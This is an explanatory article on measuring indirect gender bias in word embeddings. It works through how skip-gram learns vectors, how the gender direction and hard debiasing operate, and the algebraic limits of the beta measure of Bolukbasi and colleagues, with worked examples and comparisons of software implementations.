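# Indirect Gender Bias in Word Embeddings: The Beta Measure and Its Limits

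## Word vectors, similarity and the gender direction

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a list of numbers, called a vector. Software learns the vectors from a large body of text, and words with related meanings end up with similar vectors. The vectors also reflect how the text's writers describe women and men. Researchers call it direct bias when a word that is gender-neutral by definition lies closer to one gender than the other. In a well-known embedding of Google News articles, for example, "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man".

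Gender can also affect the distance between two neutral words. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football" in the same embedding, plausibly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) called this effect indirect bias and proposed measuring it with beta, the relative change in two words' similarity after gender is removed from both vectors. Computing beta requires a measure of similarity and a direction in the embedding that represents gender.

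### How text becomes vectors

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard described in similar ways, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green.

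Skip-gram, one of two algorithms in a software package called word2vec, does something similar by arithmetic. It first gives each word two random vectors, one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour, then moves a small window along the text. At "tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes "apricot" as the target and "jam" as a true neighbour, and it draws a few random words, such as "aardvark", as false neighbours. For each pair, it computes the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) and converts the result, x, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that the neighbour is true. It then adjusts the vectors slightly, moving "apricot" towards "jam" and away from "aardvark". The probabilities are not kept after training, and the embedding consists of the target vectors or, sometimes, the sum of each word's two vectors.

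This procedure never compares two target words directly, and their vectors can end up close even if the words never appear near each other in the text. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) cites corpus research in which "road" and "street" almost never appear within the same window, although they are near-synonyms. They have similar neighbours, so training pulls both target vectors towards the same neighbour vectors. Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence. In their example, "wrote" is a first-order associate of "book" because the two words appear near each other, and a second-order associate of "said" because those two have similar neighbours.

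Skip-gram can also relate words through longer chains of co-occurrence. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, studied words that have no neighbours in common but whose neighbours share neighbours. (They call this second-order overlap, though the textbook would count it as third-order.) For example, "Party" might occur with "Communist" and "Government" with "British", while "Communist" and "British" both occur with "authorities". To isolate the effect, they trained skip-gram on artificial word pairs and measured the distance between target words as one minus the cosine, where 0 means the same direction. The average distance was 0.79 for targets with nothing in common and 0.0 for targets linked only through their neighbours' neighbours. A simpler method that only weights co-occurrence counts gave 1.0 in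 both cases, so it missed the link. The experiment shows that skip-gram picks up these indirect links, but not how much they contribute in a news corpus, where the patterns are less clear-cut.

Raw counts can be misleading about gender because writers leave out what readers expect. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting these pairs alone would make "nurse" seem more masculine than "quarterback". The embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", which Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute to second-order learning.

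Embeddings of this sort are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. In 2016 they were standard inputs to systems for ranking documents, analysing sentiment and parsing résumés. Current language models compute vectors in context. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, describe a language model as a function from a whole input sequence to a vector, so "receptionist" has a different representation in each sentence. Vectors are still in use, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of their textbook, call embeddings "the fundamental internal unit for meaning representation". But a single score for a pair of words requires one fixed vector per word, which current models don't have beyond their input layer.

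### Similarity and projection

The inner product is a rough guide to similarity because it is large when two vectors have large values in the same dimensions, but it also tends to be larger for longer vectors. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors corrects for this and gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital", and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry", using only counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each word. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1, so the inner product equals the cosine.

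A made-up two-dimensional embedding shows the arithmetic. The first coordinate stands for gender, with positive values for female, and the second stands for everything else. "Receptionist" is at (0.6, 0.8), "softball" at (0.8, 0.6) and "football" at (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. The similarity of "receptionist" and "softball" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For "receptionist" and "football" it is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees.

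A word's projection onto a direction is the inner product of its vector with a vector of length 1 in that direction. If the gender direction g is (1, 0), the gender projections are 0.6 for "receptionist", 0.8 for "softball" and −0.6 for "football". Subtracting the projection times g from "receptionist" leaves (0, 0.8), the part of its vector with no gender component. Gender accounts for 0.48 of the 0.96 similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and it lowers the similarity between "receptionist" and "football" by 0.36. The second coordinate adds more to the similarity of "receptionist" with "football" (0.64) than with "softball" (0.48).

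### Finding the gender direction

The Google News embedding has 300 dimensions, none of them labeled. The obvious way to find gender among them is to subtract "he" from "she", in the hope that whatever the two words share cancels out. But "grandmother" minus "grandfather" gives a different vector from "gal" minus "guy", because each pair has its own biases and second meanings (one can grandfather a regulation, or man a station), and any finite corpus adds noise.

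Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), four of general words for the sexes (female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy) and one of first names (Mary–John). They took the difference vector of each pair, d₁ to d₁₀, and computed the first principal component, which is the unit vector g that maximizes the sum of the squares (dᵢ · g)². This direction explained most of the variance in the ten vectors. For ten random vectors, the variance falls off gradually from one component to the next, so the small number of pairs does not by itself explain the dominance of the first component.

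The researchers also checked the pairs against human judgement. Crowd workers in the United States listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers then tested how often a listed word lay nearer to the correct member of each pair. The she–he pair sorted 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones correctly, while the weakest pairs sorted 75% correctly on one list or the other. The pairs therefore track gender as people understand it, but they track stereotype about as well as definition, and g does not separate the two. Researchers still dispute whether a handful of pairs can represent gender.

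Gender-specific words are those whose definition includes a gender, such as "sister" or "businesswoman". All other words, including "nurse", count as gender-neutral. To list the gender-specific words, Bolukbasi and colleagues took a filtered vocabulary of 26,377 words, searched their dictionary definitions for terms like "female" and "husband", and then picked out by eye the 218 words that seemed clearly gendered. A classifier trained on those 218 extended the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary of three million. They call the choice of words "subjective", and some of the entries are debatable. The list includes "beard" and "estrogen", although some women have beards and men's bodies also contain estrogen. It also includes "ballerina" and "feminism", but it omits "rabbi" and "vest", even though the dictionary defines a vest as a men's undergarment. A female or male association is treated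 as part of the meaning of a word on the list, but as bias in any other word.

### Direct bias and hard debiasing

With g and a set N of neutral words in hand, direct bias is an average:

DirectBias(c) = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over every word w in N.

The absolute value stops female and male leanings from cancelling each other. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the size of its projection. At c = 0, any nonzero projection counts as 1, a standard that Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest for cases like college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. They report a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding, using c = 1.

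Bolukbasi et al. read this average absolute cosine, though it looks small, as confirming that many occupations have a substantial gender component. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed one, so the occupations' average is nearly twice what chance would produce. The average also hides the extremes, with "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The occupations fell in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81) in a second embedding, which a different algorithm had learned from web pages, so the pattern is not specific to Google News.

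Hard debiasing, the stronger of the two remedies in the 2016 paper, edits the trained word vectors in two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts each gender-neutral word's component along g and rescales the remainder to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, "receptionist" goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and then to (0, 1). "Football" also ends up at (0, 1), but this overlap is an artifact of the example, which has only one dimension left after g is removed, while the real embedding has 299.

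The second step, equalising, deals with gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Neutralising alone would leave "babysit" nearer to "grandmother", because the two gendered words also differ in ways that g does not capture. Equalising replaces the parts of both vectors outside g with their average, then places the two words at equal distances on either side of zero along g, so that both vectors again have length 1. Every neutral word is then as far from one as from the other. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both project towards the female side, so without centring them on zero they would receive identical vectors. Equalising also erases differences worth keeping, such as the legal sense of "grandfather".

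Debiasing worked by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. They used the embedding to generate 150 analogies on the pattern of "she is to he", and a majority of crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one returned "physician". Debiasing hardly changed scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

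### Indirect bias

Direct bias concerns the relation between neutral words and gender itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine deleting every gendered word from the embedding, from "she" and "he" to "beard" and "uterus". "Receptionist" would then have no gendered words to be close to, so it could show no direct bias, but it would still be closer to "softball" than to "football". They call an association between two gender-neutral words indirect bias when it arises from gender. The hard part is deciding whether it does. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean strongly male, but they are similar because mathematicians do geometry.

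The terminology comes from research on discrimination in automated decisions, which took it from law. Direct discrimination explicitly burdens a protected group, while indirect discrimination imposes the same burden through rules that never mention the group, whether or not anyone intends it. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008) that deleting the sensitive attributes from a dataset is not enough to prevent indirect discrimination when background knowledge is available.

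*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the journal version of that work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, uses made-up numbers to show how a postcode can stand in for race. A lender's records don't include race. In them, 25% of applicants across New York City have a bad credit rating, compared with 95% in one neighbourhood. According to census data, 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Even if the 5% without a bad rating were all black, 75 of every 80 black residents would still have one. That is about 94%, more than three and a half times the city's rate.

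"Softball" in the embedding is like the postcode in the lending case, but the parallel is incomplete. The lending case has people, a decision about each of them, and a census that independently links the neighbourhood to race. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that an embedding has no individuals and no decision. They also had no ground truth for how much of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" is due to gender, so they used the gender direction in place of a census.

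## Beta: indirect bias as a share of similarity

Direct bias is an average over single words, so it does not depend on how close two neutral words are to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a different measure for the closeness of "receptionist" to "softball", which would remain even if every gendered word were deleted. Beta takes a pair of words and gives the share of their similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed from both. It still requires "she", "he" and the other gendered pairs to compute the gender direction g, but it compares only the two words of interest.

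The 2016 paper acknowledges that most associations combine gender with other factors, and that the two can be hard to separate. Beta separates them by assumption, attributing to gender whatever similarity is lost when g is removed from the word vectors and the rest to other factors.

### Deriving the formula

Let w and v be the vectors of the two words, each of length 1. The part of w that lies along the gender direction g is w_g = (w · g)g, where w · g is the gender projection. The remainder, w_⊥ = w − w_g, is perpendicular (⊥) to g.

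The same split divides the similarity of two words. A vector along g has an inner product of zero with any vector at right angles to g, so the cross terms vanish:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w_⊥ · v_⊥

The product of the two gender projections is positive when both words lean towards the same gender and negative when they lean opposite ways. One could stop here and report that product as a fraction of the whole. Bolukbasi and colleagues go a step further. A remainder is shorter than the original vector, with a length of √(1 − (w · g)²), so they rescale both remainders to length 1 and then take the inner product. This gives the cosine of the angle between the remainders. Beta is the drop from the original similarity to this new one, as a fraction of the original:

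β(w, v) = [w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥) / (‖w_⊥‖ ‖v_⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If two words have a positive similarity and a beta of 0.67, or 67%, removing gender cuts their similarity to a third of what it was. A beta of zero means no change, and a negative beta means the words are more alike without gender.

The earlier two-dimensional embedding is too small to illustrate this, because removing g leaves only one dimension. In three dimensions, with gender again as the first coordinate, "receptionist" could be at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their similarity is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Removing the gender coordinate leaves (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.48, 0.64), both of length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6, so beta is (0.744 − 0.6) / 0.744, or about 19%.

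In this example, the gender term contributes 0.36 of the 0.744 similarity, or 48%. Removing it leaves 0.384, but rescaling the remainders to unit length raises their inner product to 0.6, which offsets most of the drop.

Bolukbasi and colleagues check the formula against three special cases. The beta of a word with itself is zero, which they consider reasonable because a word's similarity to itself should not depend on gender. Beta is also zero when neither word has a gender component. When both words consist only of gender, they give beta as 1. This last value is a convention, since the remainders then have length zero and the formula divides zero by zero. It also conflicts with the first case, which gives a beta of zero for two words that both equal g, because their vectors are identical. This does not matter in practice, because noise in the data gives every actual word vector some remainder.

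### The softball–football case

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the measure by subtracting the vector for "football" from the vector for "softball" and projecting their occupation words onto the difference. A word's position on this axis depends on how much more similar it is to one sport than to the other. They listed the five most extreme occupations at each end and reported the beta between each occupation and the sport at its end. They then repeated the procedure on the hard-debiased embedding.

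| Rank | Softball end | Beta with "softball" | Softball end after debiasing | Football end | Beta with "football" | Football end after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pitcher | −1% | pitcher | footballer | 2% | footballer |
| 2 | bookkeeper | 20% | infielder | businessman | 31% | cleric |
| 3 | receptionist | 67% | major leaguer | pundit | 10% | vice chancellor |
| 4 | registered nurse | 29% | bookkeeper | maestro | 42% | lecturer |
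| 5 | waitress | 35% | investigator | cleric | 2% | midfielder |

"Homemaker" is outside the top five, but the paper gives its beta with "softball" as 38%.

The contrast between "pitcher" and "receptionist" is the best argument for the measure. Removing gender barely changes the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball", because softball teams have pitchers, but it removes two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", which have no such connection. "Footballer" and "football" are an even harder test. The paper describes both words as strongly male, so a measure that only registered a shared gender leaning would give the pair a high score. Beta is only 2%, because the words have so much else in common.

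Bolukbasi and colleagues overstate the role of gender when they write that it can "largely" explain the similarity of "receptionist", "waitress" and "homemaker" to "softball", and that of "businessman" and "maestro" to "football". Of these five words, only "receptionist" has a beta above one half. By the paper's own measure, 62% of the similarity between "homemaker" and "softball" is unrelated to g.

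The axis also reflects differences other than gender. "Cleric" is among the five occupations nearest to "football" with a beta of 2%, and after debiasing it moves up to second place, followed by "vice chancellor" and "lecturer". Perhaps the axis partly separates regions. Softball is mainly a North American sport in English-language news, while "football" also appears in papers from Britain and Africa, where universities have vice chancellors and football teams have midfielders.

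Beta also does not quite measure the comparison that motivated it, which was that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". The 67% concerns only the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and the paper gives no beta for "receptionist" and "football". A female-leaning word can end up at the softball end because gender raises its similarity to "softball", lowers its similarity to "football", or both.

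### What recommends the measure

Beta needs no labels beyond the pairs that define g. Few people could say what percentage of the association between "homemaker" and "softball" is due to gender, and the filtered vocabulary of 26,377 words contains about 348 million pairs, too many to label by hand. Beta can be computed for nearly all of them from three inner products each: w · v, w · g and v · g.

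Beta also gives a graded result, placing "bookkeeper" between "pitcher" and "receptionist", whereas a yes-or-no test would have to group it with one or the other. The method is not specific to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that their analysis extends to a subspace of several dimensions, and they define their debiasing algorithms for sets of words rather than pairs to allow for racial or religious bias.

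Later researchers adopted the definition with little change. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) restates beta and uses it to decide which of a word's neighbours are close to it because of gender. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) repeats the formula as one definition of indirect bias among others, and calls the concept "less well defined" than direct bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) still distinguishes direct from indirect bias, and attributes the popularity of geometric measures to their simplicity.

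### How software computes it

The code that Bolukbasi and colleagues released has one script for finding gender-specific words and another for debiasing, but none for beta. Anyone who wanted to use the measure had to implement the formula themselves or use someone else's code.

Responsibly, an open-source Python package, follows the paper closely. Its function for computing beta rescales both word vectors to length 1 and then applies the formula above. A second function repeats the softball–football exercise for any two words. It sorts a list of occupations along the axis between the two words, then computes beta between each of the most extreme occupations and the word at the nearer end.

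Responsibly's *Demo* runs this on the full Google News embedding and reproduces most of the published figures. Beta is 67% for "receptionist", 42% for "maestro", 29% for "registered nurse", 20% for "bookkeeper", 10% for "pundit", and 2% for both "cleric" and "footballer". The demo's lists omit "pitcher", so they cannot confirm its published beta of −1%, but they add "paralegal" at the softball end, with a beta of 37%. The two figures that differ from the paper's are "waitress", at 32% instead of 35%, and "businessman", at 17% instead of 31%.

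The package's documentation gives a different formula from its code. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page marked as work in progress, defines indirect bias as the product of the two gender projections divided by the similarity. This is the simpler measure without the rescaling, and it gives 48% in the three-dimensional example above, where beta is 19%. The gap is much smaller for typical occupation words. If both gender projections and the similarity are 0.2, the simpler formula gives 20% and beta is about 17%.

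The simpler formula also fails the first special case. According to the demo, "she" has a gender projection of 0.47 in the Google News embedding, so the documentation's version would attribute 22% of the word's similarity with itself to gender. Rescaling reduces this share to zero.

*Fair Embedding Engine* (Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar, 2020) describes a second library that includes beta among its metrics. The library's *Source code for fee.metrics.indirect_bias* rescales the remainders, as the paper does. Its function for a pair of words doesn't rescale the input vectors, so the result equals beta only if they already have length 1.

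A programmer who works from the paper alone could also get g wrong. The paper describes a principal component analysis of the ten difference vectors, but according to a comment in Responsibly's code, the original program centres each pair on its midpoint and analyses the twenty resulting vectors, one for each word. Standard software for this analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. The average of ten female-minus-male differences is mostly gender, so following the paper literally would remove much of what the pairs have in common. Centring each pair avoids this because the two vectors in each pair then sum to zero, so the average is already zero.

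In the demo, the first component found this way explains 61% of the variance in the Google News embedding and 53% in fastText, an embedding released by Facebook. The Responsibly package stops with an error if the component explains less than 50%. This cut-off comes from the package, not the 2016 paper.

### Judging the improvement by eye

The crowd ratings of analogies tested only direct bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no ground truth for indirect bias, and they write that the algorithm's performance on it is hard to quantify. Instead, they report "promising qualitative improvements" in the softball–football lists.

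The lists look better after debiasing. At the softball end, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replace "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". At the football end, "vice chancellor", "lecturer" and "midfielder" replace "businessman", "pundit" and "maestro". Some of the new words probably appear because debiasing removed a male association rather than a female one. Men play major league baseball, so "major leaguer" would have been farther from "softball" in the original embedding, even though the two sports are similar.

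"Bookkeeper" fits the story less well. It falls from second place to fourth only because two baseball words overtake it, and it remains the nearest to "softball" among occupations with no connection to the game. In Responsibly's rerun, which lacks "pitcher", it is third on the debiased list. Its position on the axis falls from 0.179 to 0.104, a 42% drop. This is about twice its beta of 20%, because the position also depends on the word's similarity to "football".

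A beta of 20% implies that most of the similarity between "bookkeeper" and "softball" will remain, which agrees with the list. Neither shows why the words are similar. The news articles may connect bookkeepers with softball for a reason unrelated to gender, or through gender associations that g does not capture, and beta would be the same in either case. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because "bookkeeper" is eighth on the paper's list of the occupations that lean most towards "she".

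Beta could not have served as the test either, because the neutralising step of hard debiasing is the same operation that beta simulates. After that step, neutral words have no gender component left to remove, so the beta of any two of them is zero. In the demo, every beta in the two lists is zero to six decimal places after debiasing, including that of "bookkeeper" with "softball".

The evidence that debiasing reduces indirect bias therefore consists of ten positions on one axis, which the researchers chose. A few dozen other axes, or raters who did not know which embedding produced each list, would have made the case stronger. The paper concludes that hard debiasing "significantly reduces both direct and indirect gender bias". The crowd ratings support this for direct bias, but a single example is far from enough to establish it for indirect bias.

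### Gendered words among the examples

The case study should not have included "waitress" and "businessman", because both are on the paper's list of 218 gender-specific words, and indirect bias is defined as an association between two gender-neutral words. If "softball" is close to "waitress" because of gender, that is a direct bias of "softball", just as closeness to "woman" would be. The formula does not exclude such pairs, since it can be applied to any two vectors.

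Bolukbasi and colleagues were more careful elsewhere, leaving out words like "businesswoman" when they listed the occupations that lean furthest towards "she" and "he". Responsibly is inconsistent in the same way. By default, it uses only neutral occupations to compute direct bias, but it includes gendered ones when it finds the extreme words between "softball" and "football".

Debiasing also affects gendered words differently from neutral ones. "Receptionist" and "softball" both lose their gender components, whereas "waitress" keeps its own and moves away from "softball" only because "softball" has changed. The equalising step replaces the parts of "businessman" and "businesswoman" that lie outside g with their average.

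This may explain why these two words are the only ones whose betas differ between the paper and the rerun. If Bolukbasi and colleagues took the second similarity from the debiased embedding instead of computing it from the formula, the result would differ only for gendered words. A gender projection of about 0.3 for "waitress" would turn 32% into 35%. For "businessman", averaging with "businesswoman" could plausibly account for the larger gap between 17% and 31%. Neither the paper nor the package documents this, so the explanation is a conjecture.

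The case study still holds without the two words, but the evidence is weaker. At the softball end, "receptionist", "homemaker", "registered nurse" and "bookkeeper" are neutral by definition and have betas from 67% down to 20%. At the football end, "maestro" is the only remaining word with a beta above 10%. Whether it is neutral is debatable, because English speakers use it for conductors of either sex, but the Italian word is masculine and has a feminine form, "maestra".

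## What the beta formula registers and what it misses

In the softball–football case study, "receptionist" has a beta of 67% with "softball" and "bookkeeper" has 20%, although both are among the occupations that lean most towards "she". The algebra of the formula shows that most of this gap comes from how similar each word is to "softball" overall. The derivations and worked figures here are this reference's own, based on the 2016 definition.

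### Three numbers

Write s for the similarity w · v, and a and b for the gender projections w · g and v · g. The inner product of the two remainders is then s − ab, and their lengths are √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²). Putting these into the definition gives

β = 1 − (s − ab) / (s × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)))

Beta therefore depends only on s, a and b. Each remainder occupies 299 dimensions of the Google News embedding, but these affect beta only through s. Two pairs of words with the same values of s, a and b have the same beta, even if one pair shares a topic and the other only a stereotype.

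Beta can be written as 1 − r/s, where r = (s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Here r is the cosine between the two remainders, which is the similarity of the words after the gender component is removed.

When the projections are small, dividing by the square root is almost the same as multiplying by 1 + (a² + b²)/2, so

β ≈ ab/s − (a² + b²)/2

The first term of the approximation is the product of the projections divided by the similarity, which is the simpler measure in the Responsibly package's documentation. The second term comes from rescaling the remainders to length 1 and does not depend on the similarity. For two words that each have a projection of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.20 to each other, the approximation gives 4.00% and the exact formula gives 4.04%.

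The examples below use larger projections, a = 0.30 and b = 0.35, to make the effects easy to see. Some words in the Google News embedding do have projections this large. *Hands-on Tutorial*, a notebook that accompanies the code of the 2016 paper, computes projections onto the difference between "she" and "he" and gets 0.30 for "registered nurse" and 0.35 for "actress". But only five words on its list of professions reach 0.30 in the female direction, and none does in the male direction, where the largest projection is −0.24, for "maestro". The approximation is too rough for projections this large, so all the figures come from the exact formula.

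### The effect of low similarity

The table keeps a at 0.30 and changes the other two numbers.

| b | Similarity s | Similarity without gender, r | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 106% |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −129% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −5% |
| −0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −41% |
| −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 106% |

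The gender projections are the same across the first four rows, so their product contributes 0.105 to the similarity in each. Beta still ranges from 1% to 106% because the rest of the similarity changes. A high beta can mean that two words are strongly gendered, or just that they have little else in common.

Beta is also unstable when the similarity s is low. At s = 0.40, a change of 0.01 in the similarity moves beta by less than one percentage point. At s = 0.10, the same change moves it by more than ten, to 95% if the similarity rises and 119% if it falls. Similarities could easily differ by 0.01 between two trainings on the same text, so beta is unreliable when the similarity is this low.

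The best-known beta of all probably comes from this region. *Word Bias*, a page from a course on word embeddings, gives she–he projections in the Google News embedding of 0.33 for "receptionist", 0.26 for "bookkeeper" and 0.26 for "softball". With the projections and beta known, one can solve the formula for the similarity:

s = ab / (1 − (1 − β) × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)))

This gives a similarity to "softball" of about 0.12 for "receptionist" and 0.27 for "bookkeeper". The products of the projections are much closer, at 0.086 and 0.069. If "bookkeeper" had the same similarity to "softball" as "receptionist", its beta would be more than 50% instead of 20%.

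These are rough estimates, because the she–he direction only approximates the g of the 2016 paper. *Hands-on Tutorial* gives 0.27 for "receptionist" where the course gives 0.33, probably because the course subtracts the raw vectors of "she" and "he" without rescaling them to length 1. Using the lower projections reduces both estimated similarities, but the estimate for "bookkeeper" is still more than twice the estimate for "receptionist".

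The 67% is still correct, since removing the gender direction eliminates most of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". But that similarity was small to begin with. In absolute terms, removing gender lowers the similarity to "softball" by about 0.08 for "receptionist" and 0.05 for "bookkeeper", a real difference but much smaller than the threefold one the betas imply.

### Values above 1 and below 0

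Bolukbasi and colleagues label the column of betas in their table "gender portion", but beta can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 expected of a portion. It exceeds 1 whenever s is positive but smaller than ab. In the row with s = 0.10, gender contributes 0.105 to the similarity, which would be very slightly negative without it. Beta is therefore 1.06, a coherent result but an odd one to describe as a portion of the similarity.

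Negative values are harder to interpret because they have two causes. One is that the two words are associated with opposite genders. With b = −0.35 and s = 0.40, removing the gender component raises the words' similarity from 0.40 to 0.57. "Softball" and "baseball" also have projections of opposite sign, 0.26 and −0.07 in *Word Bias*. An association with gender that makes two words less similar is arguably as much a bias as one that makes them more similar, but a researcher who looks only for high betas will miss it.

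The other cause is rescaling. If b = 0, the second word has no gender component, and the formula reduces to

β = 1 − 1/√(1 − a²)

For a = 0.30, beta is −5%, however similar the two words are. Removing the gender component from the first word leaves a vector of length 0.95, and stretching it back to length 1 increases its inner product with every word that has no gender component. So beta can be nonzero even when gender has no effect, and we should expect small negative values for any pair in which only one word is gendered.

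This affects how to interpret the beta of −1% between "pitcher" and "softball". If the projection of "softball" is 0.26, a word with no gender component would have a beta of −4% with it. So the −1% is not evidence that gender makes the two words less similar. If anything, "pitcher" has a slight gender component in the same direction as "softball".

Hard debiasing rescales vectors in the same way, which justifies the rescaling if beta is meant to predict the effect of debiasing. For two neutral words, r is exactly their similarity in the debiased embedding, so beta correctly predicts how much that similarity will change. A pair with a beta of −5% will become 5% more similar. But the paper also uses beta to measure how much gender contributed to the original similarity, which is a different quantity.

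### Zero and negative similarity

When s is negative, beta has the wrong sign because the formula divides by a negative number. In the row with b = 0.35 and s = −0.10, both words lean female and gender raises their similarity from −0.23 to −0.10, so beta should be positive, but it is −129%. In the last row, the words lean in opposite directions and gender lowers their similarity, yet beta is 106%, the same as for two female-leaning words with a similarity of +0.10.

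Replacing v with −v reverses the signs of both s and b, which leaves beta unchanged. A beta of 106% may therefore describe two words that gender makes more similar or two that it makes less similar, and only the sign of their similarity, s, distinguishes these cases. Averages of beta over many word pairs should exclude pairs with negative similarity.

Beta is undefined at s = 0 and takes extreme values when s is close to zero. With projections of 0.30 and 0.35, beta is 1,163% at s = 0.01 and −1,187% at s = −0.01. Responsibly's function for computing beta divides by the similarity without checking its size or sign, so it returns values like these without a warning.

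The other undefined case is 0/0, which arises for two words whose vectors lie entirely along the gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues set β to 1 in this case. If two words move towards g while the angle between their remainders stays the same, their similarity s approaches 1, so β = 1 − r/s approaches 1 − r, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The limit is 1 only if the remainders are at right angles. That is a reasonable assumption for two words with nothing in common except gender, since random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but it does not follow from the formula.

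### Near-synonyms

If two words have the same gender projection, so that a = b, the square root in the formula is simply 1 − a², and

β = 1 − (s − a²) / (s(1 − a²)) = (s − sa² − s + a²) / (s(1 − a²)) = a²(1 − s) / (s(1 − a²))

Because the numerator contains the factor 1 − s, beta approaches zero as the similarity s approaches 1, however gendered the words are. For example, two words with projections of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90 have a beta of only about 6%, even though their projections are well above the 0.47 that "she" has in Responsibly's demo.

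Two nearly identical vectors have nearly identical remainders, and once these are rescaled to length 1, they are almost as close as the original vectors were, so their beta is close to zero. This is the right result for true synonyms, because two words for the same job will be similar whether or not the job has a female stereotype. The limiting case is a word paired with itself, which has a beta of exactly zero.

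The formula gives any closely related pair a low score, which weakens one argument for the measure based on the beta of only 2% between "footballer" and "football". The 2% shows that the two words remain similar without g, but not that beta has detected a legitimate reason for the similarity.

The difference matters when a stereotype makes the words similar. Suppose writers use the same adjectives and domestic details to describe receptionists and hairdressers because both are stereotypically women's jobs. Skip-gram would place the words close together partly because of those descriptions. If the effect lies outside g, it raises s without raising a or b, so beta falls and the pair looks less biased as this kind of bias increases.

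### Why beta is zero after debiasing

The most serious limit concerns the use of beta to evaluate debiasing. After hard debiasing, a = b = 0 for any two neutral words, and the formula becomes

β = 1 − s/s = 0

If debiasing removes the same direction g that beta uses, beta is zero for every pair of neutral words with a nonzero similarity. The proof doesn't depend on the words, the text or whether the debiasing succeeded. Two words could have a similarity of 0.90 due entirely to stereotypes, and their beta would still be zero.

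Beta cannot test whether hard debiasing has removed bias, because recomputing it for the debiased words would give zero throughout. In *Second Order WinoBias*, classifiers could still recover the original gender leaning of hard-debiased words with 92% to 95% accuracy. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, make the general point that using the same sets of words to measure and mitigate bias makes it easy to overestimate the effect of the mitigation. The problem is worse with beta, because it uses the same gender direction as hard debiasing, which guarantees a perfect score.

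Gendered words keep their projections after hard debiasing, but beta is no more informative for them. In Responsibly's demo, "she" has a projection of 0.443 after debiasing and every neutral word has zero, so the formula for b = 0 gives a beta of −12% between "she" and any neutral word, including both "nurse" and "table".

A method can also lower beta by removing only part of the gender component. Suppose it halves the component along g in both words of the main example and rescales the vectors to length 1. The similarity drops from 0.40 to 0.35, and beta drops from 17% to 5%. The remainders point in the same directions as before, so r is still 0.33. By this measure, the method has removed more than two thirds of the indirect bias, even though it only rescaled the parts of the vectors outside g.

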